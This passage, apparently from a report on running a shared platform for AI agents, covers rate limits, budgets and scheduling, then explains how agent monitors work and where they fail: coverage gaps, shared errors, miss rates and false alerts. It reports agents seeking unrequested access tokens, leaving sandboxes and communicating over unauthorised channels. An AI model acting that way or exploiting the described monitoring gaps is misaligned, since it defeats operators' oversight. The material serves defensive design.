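Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers several of these limits in one product. Its *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains how a customer can limit traffic by caller, target service or tool. A request must pass every limit that applies to it, and AWS also enforces its own ceiling. Setting a caller's rate to zero blocks it, although the change can take 30 seconds to reach the whole system. At the Ring 3 rate, an agent with a full bucket could send another 160 requests in that time. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, the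 gateway checks request limits before forwarding a request. Token limits are harder to enforce exactly, because they also count the model's output, whose length isn't known in advance.

### Dividing scarce capacity fairly

When owners together want more capacity than the platform has, the operator must decide how much each one gets. Equal shares waste capacity if some owners need less than theirs. Max-min fairness limits each owner to what it asks for and divides any unused share equally among the owners that want more. If three owners share a processor and one wants only 20% of it, the other two can each have 40%. The operator can also give some owners a larger weight, and so a larger share, for example because they pay more.

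Sharing resources fairly is harder when owners need different ones. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to several resources. An owner's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest fraction of. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) keeps these fractions as equal as possible across owners.

Suppose a machine has 36 processor cores and 72 GB of memory. Each of Ana's agents needs 1 core and 4 GB, and each of Ben's needs 3 cores and 2 GB. Ana's dominant resource is memory because each of her agents takes 1/18 of the memory but only 1/36 of the cores. Ben's is cores because each of his agents takes 1/12 of the cores but only 1/36 of the memory. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) gives Ana 12 agents and Ben 8. Ana then has 48 GB of memory and Ben has 24 cores, which is two thirds of the machine's total for each resource, and no cores are left.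 If the operator had split the machine in half, Ana could have run only 9 agents and Ben 6.

Ghodsi and colleagues show that, under DRF, no owner would be better off with an equal split, and no owner can get more by lying about its needs. If Ana claimed that each of her agents needed 2 cores, she could run 9 agents instead of 12. But she could gain by falsely registering as two owners, which would let her run about 15 agents and Ben only 5.

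DRF also assumes that each owner needs its resources in fixed proportions. This assumption fits a batch job better than an agent, which may wait a minute for its model to respond and then need several cores to run a program.

### Quotas and priority in Google's Borg

Google relies less on rules like Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) because its teams buy capacity in advance. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that runs the company's own programs. Each user has a quota that limits the processor time, memory and other resources they can request at a given priority, usually for some months. Borg checks the quota when a user submits a job and immediately rejects the job if it exceeds the quota.

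Google sells no more high-priority quota than its machines can supply, so a high-priority job within quota will normally run. It oversells low-priority quota, and every user has an unlimited amount at the lowest priority. Borg may accept a low-priority job and then leave it waiting because no machine has room.

If a job needs space, Borg can stop, or pre-empt, lower-priority jobs, starting with the lowest, and return them to the queue. Production jobs, which include services such as Gmail, cannot pre-empt one another, since that could set off a chain of displaced jobs. A program can request a warning so that it has time to save its work, but the warning arrives only about 80% of the time.

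Pre-emption is riskier for agents than for batch jobs. Borg can usually restart a batch job, but an agent stopped between placing an order and recording the confirmation may place the order again. The operator should therefore pre-empt agents only between steps that are safe to repeat.

*Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) compares records of Google's clusters from May 2011 and May 2019. By 2019, Borg had gained a queue that holds batch jobs until there is room, and a system called Autopilot that adjusts a job's limits to its actual use. The 2019 records also show that Borg stops child jobs when their parent ends, which would be a useful rule for child agents. Pre-emption and other forced removals affected about 3.2% of all jobs and resource reservations, but under 0.2% of production jobs.

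Most users ask for as much as they think they might need, because a job with too little may crash. Production jobs used only about 30% of the processor time that Borg, Google's cluster manager, had allocated to them. Google therefore promises jobs more resources than its machines have and counts on the jobs not needing them all at once. If they do need them all at once, a shortage of processor time slows the jobs down, whereas a shortage of memory forces Borg to stop some of them.

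Tirmazi and colleagues also found that the largest 1% of jobs used over 99% of processor time and memory. When sizes vary this much, small jobs can wait a very long time behind large ones. In a simple queue with one server, the average wait, measured in average job lengths, is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (*C*² + 1)/2

Here ρ is the share of time the server is busy, and *C*² is the variance of job sizes divided by the square of their mean. If the server is busy half the time and *C*² is 1, the average wait equals the average job length. For processor use in Google's 2019 data, *C*² was about 23,000, which would make the average wait about 11,500 times the average job length at the same load. Tirmazi and colleagues caution that real clusters are far more complex than this model, but conclude that schedulers need to keep the largest jobs from delaying the rest. Agents' workloads may be less uneven, but an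 operator can measure the variation and give the heaviest agents a separate queue.

### Token budgets and spending caps

A rate limit controls how quickly an agent uses a resource, while a budget caps the total. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap that an owner can set when starting a hosted agent. The platform adds up the cost of model tokens, web searches ($10 per 1,000) and running time ($0.08 an hour). Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes a monthly spending cap for each project.

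| Cap | What it covers | When the platform checks it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One session, including all its threads | Before each model request | The session pauses and resumes if the owner raises the cap |
| Docker | One session, or a named group of agents in it | Between turns | The run stops until somebody changes the configuration |
| Google | One project for a month | With a delay of about 10 minutes | The owner pays for any overspending during the delay |

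None of these caps is exact. Anthropic lets requests already in progress finish, so each thread can overshoot by one request. If 20 threads each start a 50-cent request just before the session reaches a $5 cap, the session could cost almost $15. During Google's ten-minute delay, an agent that sends 5 requests a second could send 3,000 more.

Some spending also falls outside the caps. Anthropic applies a deployment's cap to each session separately, so a deployment that starts a session every hour with a $20 cap could cost $480 a day. Docker keeps its totals in memory, so they return to zero when the server restarts. Anthropic's cap does not count the agent's purchases, so the purchasing agent's £180 order for paper would use none of its session budget. The operator has to limit purchases where the payment happens. In August, AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock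 AgentCore* (2026) announced a service that lets agents pay for online tools and content from a digital wallet and enforces payment limits in the infrastructure.

Khan compared ways to cap spending by giving agents with a retry loop a budget of two cents. Five common methods failed to keep spending within the budget in all 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps, which is a poor measure of cost. The other two added up the cost after each call, so they always allowed one call too many. A program that reserved the likely maximum cost before each call never exceeded the budget. Khan wrote that program, but a four-line counter with the same cost estimate did equally well for a single agent. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent trials would.

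Child agents that share a budget can overspend it if they read the balance at the same time, just as simultaneous requests can get past Open Policy Agent's running count. An ordinary counter allowed overspending in all 30 of Khan's runs, while three designs that prevented children from spending the same money twice never did.

Reserving money in advance can also block calls that the agent could afford. Khan's default estimate was four to six times the actual cost. If the program estimated a 25-cent call at five times its cost, or $1.25, it would refuse the call to an agent with $1 left. The method is also unreliable for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden tokens that the limit on output length does not cover.

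An operator cannot rely on agents to manage their own budgets. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether five frontier agents could predict at each step how much more of their budget they would need, and warn the user when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks that would probably fail. The correlation between an agent's ability and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35. The paper also found that training can improve this awareness, so later models may do better.

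### When limits cause harm

A limit that is too low can increase the load it was meant to reduce. Suppose the Ring 3 agent with 90 refused requests retries all the remaining requests every second. It would make 855 attempts to get those 90 through, and the platform would refuse 765 of them. If the harness passes each error message to the model, the retries also use tokens. The platform should therefore state in each refusal how long to wait, and the harness should wait that long without calling the model.

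A low budget can also waste money. If a task needs $1.20 and the platform ends the run at $1, the owner may have spent a dollar for nothing. Anthropic's pause keeps the files and history, so the owner can add money and continue. Docker makes the stop final because the owner chose the ceiling. Early warnings would help in both cases. CFOtech Asia reports that Google Cloud can email customers when they reach 50%, 80% and 100% of a monthly limit.

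Limits based on average use slow down agents whose work comes in bursts. The purchasing agent averages 100 actions a day, or one every 14.4 minutes. If the operator held it to that pace, the agent would need over four and a half hours to read the pages of 20 suppliers. If unused actions could accumulate, up to 100, the agent could read all the pages at once and still take no more than 200 actions in a day.

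Spending varies in the same way. Anthropic reports that companies pay an average of about $13 for each day a developer uses Claude Code, and that 90% of users stay below $30 a day. A daily cap of $13 would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, and even a $30 cap would affect some people with large tasks. An operator can base the cap on an owner's busiest normal days and allow temporary increases on request. New owners have no such history, so they need a cautious default. The operator can also lower any owner's limit after misbehaviour.

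The operator could limit the purchasing agent to one order per supplier per day across all the owner's tasks, unless the owner confirms another. This would stop a faulty agent from sending forty orders to one supplier in a minute, though a hostile owner could still place the same orders over forty days.

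## Detecting unwanted behaviour

A limit stops an agent only when it tries to exceed that limit. A purchasing agent that stays within its permissions and budget can still leak a price ceiling, follow a planted instruction or tie up a competitor's stock. The operator needs monitors to detect such behaviour, and they can detect only what appears in the records they receive.

### What the platform can observe

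One action can leave traces in five places. When the purchasing agent orders paper, its harness sends text to a model, the model returns a tool call, a program runs on the platform's machine, the program connects to the supplier, and a payment service receives a credential.

| Layer | What the operator can record | What this layer adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Text sent to the model and its output | What the agent had read, and any reasons it wrote down | What the agent's programs then did |
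| Tool calls | Tool, arguments and result | The exact request, such as forty boxes instead of four | Steps inside a script that counts as one call |
| Host activity | Programs started and files opened | What a script did on the machine | The purpose, and events on other machines |
| Network traffic | Addresses, times and volumes | Connections that no tool call mentioned | The content, if the connection is encrypted |
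| Use of credentials | Which key opened which service, and from where | Use of a stolen key outside the platform | Whether the owner wanted the purchase |

A mismatch between records from different layers can reveal more than any single record. If the network log contains a connection that matches no tool call, either a program did something the agent did not report or the log is incomplete. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI makes this kind of comparison for its own agents, checking their conversation records against network logs and system telemetry in the last stage of investigation.

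Matching the records takes work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists fragmented logs across distributed machines among the main obstacles. On the invented platform, which handles about 12 actions a second, a two-second difference between clocks leaves about 24 actions that could match a given connection. An agent identifier in every record removes most of this ambiguity. The operator may also have no records for a whole layer, for instance when an agent calls a model through its owner's private account. Records of model calls, which explain the most, also contain the most private material.

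### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks an event, or a count of events, and either raises an alert or does nothing. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an agent sends one supplier more than three identical orders in an hour. This rule would catch the agent with forty duplicate orders when it sent the fourth. The rule needs almost no compute, and the operator can tell the agent's owner exactly which condition the agent met.

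Rules fail in cases nobody foresaw. This one would miss a faulty agent that orders the wrong product once from each of forty suppliers. It would also wrongly flag an owner who sends the same order to each of four branch offices.

### Deviation from a learned baseline

A baseline detector learns what is normal for an agent and measures how far its recent behaviour departs from that. It takes counts, such as orders per day or addresses contacted, and returns a distance. For a count *x* with average μ and standard deviation σ, which measures the usual spread, the distance is

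*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

If the purchasing agent normally places five orders a day, with a standard deviation of 2, forty orders give a *z* of 17.5. A detector set to alert when *z* exceeds 3 would do so at the twelfth order, although nobody had written a rule about duplicates. Microsoft's alert for sudden changes in an agent's mix of actions applies the same idea.

The detector measures change, and most changes are harmless. An owner who furnishes a new office would cause the same alert. Chance alone produces many more alerts. An operator that tracks 20 counts for each of 10,000 agents makes 200,000 comparisons a day. About 270 of them would exceed 3 even if every count followed a normal distribution and no agent had changed. Real counts tend to have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the actual number would be higher.

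A new agent has no history, so the operator has to compare it with other purchasing agents. An agent that has misbehaved since its first day looks normal when compared with its own past behaviour. Participants in NIST's workshops did not know how to set baselines or how large a deviation should trigger a review, and Rao and colleagues also report difficulty detecting gradual drift.

### A model that reads the agent's actions

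A language model can judge an action that no rule describes. It takes a transcript of what the agent did and returns a verdict, sometimes with a reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains one such monitor in detail. Claude Code used to request its user's approval before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow these actions instead of the user.

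Simple rules run first and eliminate most of the classifier's work. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. Edits inside the user's project also run unchecked, because version control keeps a reviewable history. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of child agents. It ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it.

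The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage gives the same model the same input and asks it to reason before it decides. In Anthropic's test, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. If reasoning took 20 times as much compute as a one-word answer, the two stages would use on average about 2.7 times the compute of a one-word answer per harmless action, compared with 20 times if the model reasoned about every action.

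The model compares the action with more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, disabling logs or running untrusted code. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so an instruction to "clean up old branches" does not authorise a mass deletion of branches on a shared server.

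Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own messages because the agent might argue that a dangerous step was safe, and it removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent if a result looks hostile. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse when it received the removed material. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

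OpenAI's reviewing model checks an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception and unauthorised actions. Written reasoning can reveal a harmful purpose behind an action that looks ordinary, and Anthropic regards monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary. But reasoning may become a weaker source of evidence. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, although OpenAI says it did not intend this. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may learn to hide misconduct if training penalises it for what its reasoning reveals. A hosting platform may never receive the reasoning of another company's model, so it has good reason to start by monitoring actions.

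Auto mode protects users from agents that do more than the user wanted, so it judges actions by the user's wishes. But on a shared platform, a hostile owner can authorise harmful actions. If that owner wanted forty orders, a classifier that checks only the owner's wishes would approve them. The operator therefore has to add rules that no owner can waive, much as Anthropic later did for sending secrets outside a user's environment.

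### Decoys

A decoy is an object that no legitimate task requires, such as a fake payment credential in a file or an invented customer account. Any use of the decoy triggers an alert that needs little interpretation. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got a login error and searched its environment for other access tokens without asking. A fake token among them would have triggered an alert as soon as the agent tried it.

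Decoys produce few false alerts but miss many harmful actions. Suppose they catch only two of the platform's ten harmful actions a day, and a harmless agent uses a decoy once every ten days. Over ten days, the operator would get 20 true alerts and one false one. The other 80 harmful actions would trigger no alert, so a lack of alerts is poor evidence that no harmful actions are occurring. An alert also does not show whether a hostile owner, a planted instruction or the agent's own eagerness led it to use the fake credential.

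### Sequences of actions and groups of agents

Detectors, like permission rules, need a memory to recognise harm that builds up slowly. A hostile owner might place one order a day with a competitor's supplier for forty days and pay for none of them. A standard method of detecting this keeps a running total:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of unpaid orders on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the detector subtracts each day. Suppose honest agents average 0.1 unpaid orders a day, the allowance is 0.3, and the detector raises an alert when its total exceeds 5. An honest agent's total keeps returning to zero. The hostile owner leaves one order unpaid each day, so the total grows by 0.7 a day and passes 5 on day 8. If suppliers allow a week for payment, the operator learns of each unpaid order a week late, so the alert comes on day 15, after 15 unpaid orders.

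Detecting coordinated behaviour requires comparing records across agents. If forty agents each place one order with a small supplier, no agent's own history looks odd. A group detector sorts actions by supplier and looks for links among the agents, such as a shared payment card, nearly identical text or messages between them. Starting from shared targets also takes less computing than comparing every pair of agents, because 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs. The typical mistake is to treat coincidence as coordination, such as when a sale brings forty honest agents to one supplier in an hour.

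Agents may also exchange messages outside the platform's messaging tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models communicated through unauthorised channels during cybersecurity evaluations in July. A detector that reads only the official message log would miss these messages, so a group detector also needs host and network records.

Delegation creates another gap because a child agent receives its parent's instruction as if a user had written it, so every step the child takes can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the child returns its result, because a hostile web page may have redirected the child. If the second check finds a problem, the parent gets the result with a warning.

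### Measured error rates

A monitor can miss a harmful action or flag a harmless one. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The table shows how often monitors missed harmful actions. Some figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), and one comes from an outside test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

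| Source | Who or what checked | Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic | Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August | Auto mode | One dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August | The testers themselves | The same commands | 86% |
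| Anthropic, August | Auto mode, after improvements | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
| Machine Heart | Auto mode | 128 ambiguous requests in the running of software systems | 81% |

Miss rates for one product range from 5.7% to 81%, mostly because the tests contained different kinds of cases. A secret sent to an unknown address is easy to recognise. The 128 scenarios were ambiguous by design, and many of the risky changes in them never reached the classifier. Anthropic calls its 17% "the honest number" because the actions came from real work, but with nine misses in only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%.

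In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Monitoring a purchasing agent would involve the same difficulty in judging consent. If the agent's owner wrote "keep the office stocked", the monitor would have to decide whether this covers forty boxes of paper.

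The study's conditions favoured the classifier in its comparison with people. The testers worked in a test environment, where a wrong approval could do them no harm, and they did not know which behaviour the study measured. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A developer guarding a real database may look more closely, but Claude Code's users do habitually approve prompts, accepting 97% of them. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked in this study.

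Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

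Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tested resistance to prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the monitor's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer, so the success rate was about two thirds lower with the reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of this reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

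### Why most alerts are false

When harmful actions are rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose 10 of a platform's 1,000,000 daily actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is true.

The general formula is

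P(harmful | alert) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate (the share of all actions that are harmful), *d* the share of harmful actions the monitor detects and *f* the false positive rate. With *b* = 0.00001, the result is 0.94%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection and concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do. At auto mode's measured rates, the imbalance on the invented platform would be even greater, with about 4,000 false blocks a day for 8 true ones. Claude Code can tolerate this because a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue.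 The same rates would be intolerable if each alert shut down an agent or required a person's attention.

At ten minutes each, 1,010 alerts would occupy 21 reviewers for an eight-hour day. A second check that keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones would leave about 9 true and 10 false alerts, which one person could review in just over three hours. But the platform would then catch about 86% of harmful actions instead of 95%.

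The operator can also focus monitoring where harm is more common. Suppose 500 new agents with payment credentials take 50,000 actions a day and account for half the harmful ones. If the first monitor covered only these agents, it would raise about 5 true alerts and 50 false ones a day, so nearly one alert in eleven would be true. The operator would still need another way to find the remaining harm.

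### Errors that two checks share

The calculation for the second check assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes because they examine the same records or run on similar models. Both may also flag a harmless action that would look dangerous to anyone, such as an owner deleting all the files of an old project when closing it.

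The second check removes far fewer false alerts if even a small share of them come from actions that mislead both checks. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 false alerts come from such actions, and the second check keeps 1% of the other 900. It would pass 109 false alerts instead of 10, along with the 9 true ones, so only about 8% of the remaining alerts would be true.

Anthropic's study with testers shows that very different reviewers can miss the same dangerous commands. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers blocked only 6 of these, when they would have blocked about 16 if their decisions had been unrelated to auto mode's, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the 937 that auto mode stopped alone.

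In auto mode, the two stages use the same model and input. On the measured data, the second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false flags, but it also removed 11% of the correct flags on real overreaching actions. This raised the share of real overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

A second check is more independent of the first if it uses different evidence. For a suspicious order, the operator could look at the network log, ask the supplier whether the goods were paid for, or ask the agent's owner to confirm the quantity. The owner's answer is enough if the agent has a bug, but not if the owner is hostile and might lie.

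### Cost, coverage and speed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing overhead of monitoring agents with language models at roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored (the computing used to run the models). At this rate, if a platform spent £1 million a year on inference for its agents, monitoring all of it would cost another £200,000. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate its total monitoring cost.

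To limit overhead, OpenAI first runs small classifiers on the model's internal activity. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to the reviewing model, which can call on an investigating agent to reconstruct events and run code in an isolated environment. A platform whose agents use other companies' models usually cannot access those models' internal activity. It would need another lightweight first stage, such as fixed rules on tool calls, and its overhead could be quite different.

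OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that its first stage did not flag. This sample shows what the first stage misses, but slowly. On the invented platform, a first stage that detects 95% of harmful actions misses one every two days, and a 5% sample would include one of these missed actions about every 40 days.

A monitor also cannot detect harm in activity it does not cover. METR, an AI safety research group, studied OpenAI's internal agents that ran on models at least as capable as GPT-5.5. It estimated that only 75% to 94% of their traffic was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported on 22 October. If harm were spread evenly across the traffic, a monitor that detects 95% of the harm in what it examines would detect between 71% and 89% of all harm. A week later, OpenAI said it now monitors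 all internal Codex traffic and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

The July incident shows how much monitoring coverage matters, because it began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. When the company later replayed the recorded behaviour through its current system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also knew what had happened when it designed the new monitors,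 so the replay is weaker evidence than a new incident would be.

In a real case in September, an agent reached the internet from an isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That is fast for an investigation, but in 18 minutes an agent at Microsoft's Ring 3 limit could send about 5,400 requests. Auto mode avoids this delay by checking each action before it runs, although the agent has to wait for each check. An operator could reserve such checks for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, and examine the rest afterwards.

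### Missing standards and missing answers

Rao and colleagues report that practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and often did not know what to measure. Metrics that suit one use of AI may not suit another, so operators cannot simply copy one another's monitors. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It does not measure how common each problem is.

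The lack of ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which actions were harmful, is perhaps the most serious problem for a hosting platform. An operator can estimate a monitor's false positive rate by reviewing alerts. To estimate how much the monitor misses, the operator must find harmful actions that raised no alert. On the invented platform, a reviewer who checked 1,000 random actions a day would find a harmful one about every 100 days. Operators therefore test monitors with planted attacks, as Apollo Research did for Anthropic, but these tests measure detection only of the attacks that somebody thought to plant. A supplier's complaint may provide a genuine case, but it can arrive weeks after the order.

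Monitoring also costs money, qualified staff are hard to find, and companies have little incentive to publish incidents that others could learn from. Systems and their models change quickly, so a threshold that works now may be wrong within months. An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell it is being monitored, which would make a clean record weaker evidence that it behaves well.

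Workshop participants also said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. A good detector is of little use if nobody knows how to respond to its alerts. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June and that the company failed to act on several warning signs before the July breach.

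## Monitoring no more than necessary

An operator that keeps every record it can for fear of missing an attack mostly keeps records about people who have done nothing wrong. If 10 of the invented platform's 1,000,000 daily actions are harmful, a complete log also stores the 999,990 that are not.

### Whom excessive monitoring harms

The purchasing agent's messages contain the highest price its owner will pay, the names of staff who need supplies and their delivery addresses. An agent with access to a mailbox handles far more private information. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that if agents take over much of what people do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because one company's systems handle all of an agent's activity. Chan and colleagues warn that companies or governments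 could abuse this access for unjustified surveillance.

Monitoring also affects people who deal with the agent, such as a supplier's sales clerk or a colleague whose email is in the owner's inbox. They have no account on the platform and never accepted its terms.

Monitoring gives the platform a store of data worth stealing. If the platform keeps the content of every action for 30 days, a thief who copies the store gets about 30 million actions from all owners. Keeping the content for only seven days would reduce that to about 7 million.

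Some customers refuse to let a provider hold such a store. In June 2026, Anthropic began to keep prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had not previously kept. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), many companies in regulated industries found it difficult to use models on these terms. They would have had to notify their own customers and update contracts, and many work under rules about who may see legal or drug-safety documents. Anthropic had expected resistance and had predicted in a company report, quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success".

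### What thin records miss

Anthropic accepted that risk because it believed checking each request and then discarding it no longer worked. A thief with a stolen credential can send requests that each look ordinary, and an attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

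Some harm becomes visible only over a long period. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and hires job applicants. No single rejection reveals a bias, so an investigator would need to compare many decisions. Records also help explain an incident after somebody notices it. OpenAI could replay the July breach through its new monitors only because it had recorded the agents' behaviour.

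This is a good argument for keeping some records, but it does not establish how many. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic defends storage for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing for 30 days in particular. Anthropic's announcement also does not give the number of cases a shorter period would have missed. Rao and colleagues list the best frequency of monitoring and the burden on users among the field's open questions.

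### Five levels of collection

An operator can watch agents without storing what they do. Chan and colleagues compare this to a chat service that deletes a harmful message as it arrives but keeps no copy of the conversation. Such a monitor has to decide immediately, so it works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap. To investigate later, the operator needs a log, which can range from brief summaries to a record of every step. Chan and colleagues recommend collecting more information about agents whose work carries more risk. Their conceptual analysis does not measure how much harm each kind of record would reveal.

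The table compares five levels, using an email in which the purchasing agent tells a supplier that its owner will pay up to £210.

| Level | Record of the email | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only | One more email today | Floods, runaway loops, sudden changes in volume | Who received the email and what it contained |
| Metadata of actions | Sender, recipient, time, size and tool | Forty orders to one supplier, unfamiliar addresses, links between agents | A leak to a supplier the agent may contact |
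| Redacted content | "We can pay up to [amount]" | The fact that the agent revealed a price limit | Whether the limit was £210 or £21,000 |
| Full content | The whole text | Leaks, false statements, planted instructions | Facts outside the text, such as the owner's intentions |
| Full content, opened only after an alert | The whole text, sealed | The same problems, once something else raises an alert | Harm that raises no alert |

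Metadata can be as revealing as content. If a company's agent suddenly writes to five battery manufacturers, a competitor could guess what the company is planning without reading the messages. Redaction is also unreliable. Software may recognise a telephone number but leave in the code name of a secret project, and it may remove the figure that would have shown a fraud.

Sealing the content limits how many people read it, although the store still exists and a thief may obtain the key. How much privacy sealing gives depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate. For the monitor with about 1,010 alerts a day, reviewers would open only 0.1% of actions if they read only the flagged ones. But to understand an alert, a reviewer may read everything the agent did that day. If each alert concerned a different agent, that would be 101,000 actions, or about 10% of all actions on the platform.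 With a second check that leaves 19 alerts, reviewers would open at most 1,900 actions.

Access can vary too. Chan and colleagues distinguish between summary statistics, records without names and records that identify people. Someone might see all records, only the results of approved searches, or only specific records after giving a compelling reason. They recommend the least access that serves a legitimate purpose, and suggest that an outside adjudicator could approve requests to identify a user. There is a precedent in finance, where the US regulator of commodity trading collects identifying information about traders whose volume exceeds a threshold.

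A detector can sometimes keep a result and discard the data behind it. The running total of unpaid orders needs only one number per agent. But the alert in that example came on day 15, so if the platform deleted order details after seven days, a reviewer could not examine the earliest orders. If a supplier complained after six weeks, the evidence would be gone even if the platform kept order details for 30 days.

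### Random checks

An operator can also leave most actions unread and check a random sample. This may deter an owner who weighs the gain from misconduct against the risk of a penalty. Suppose the owner gains *g* from each harmful action that goes unchecked and loses *s* when a check exposes one. If the operator checks a fraction *q* of actions, the owner's expected result per harmful action is

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qs*

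This is negative, so misconduct does not pay, when

*q* > *g*/(*g* + *s*)

To deter harmful actions when the gain is 10 and the penalty is 90, the operator has to check more than 10% of actions. If a check misses 17% of the harmful actions it examines, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test on real overreaching actions, the operator has to check more than about 12%. The owner should know roughly how often the operator checks, because secret checks don't deter anyone, but must not be able to predict which actions it will check.

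A larger penalty reduces the checking required. With a penalty of 990, checking anything above 1% would be enough. But a stranger who can abandon an account loses little beyond the deposit. If that deposit is £398 and a false order would bring in £18,000, the operator would have to check about 98% of such orders. Harsher penalties also do more damage when the operator imposes them by mistake.

Even a low checking rate will probably expose repeated misconduct. The chance of seeing at least one of *n* harmful actions is

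1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the operator checks 5% of actions, it has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 harmful actions, and an 87% chance if there are 40. These figures assume that the operator selects each action independently and recognises harm when it sees it.

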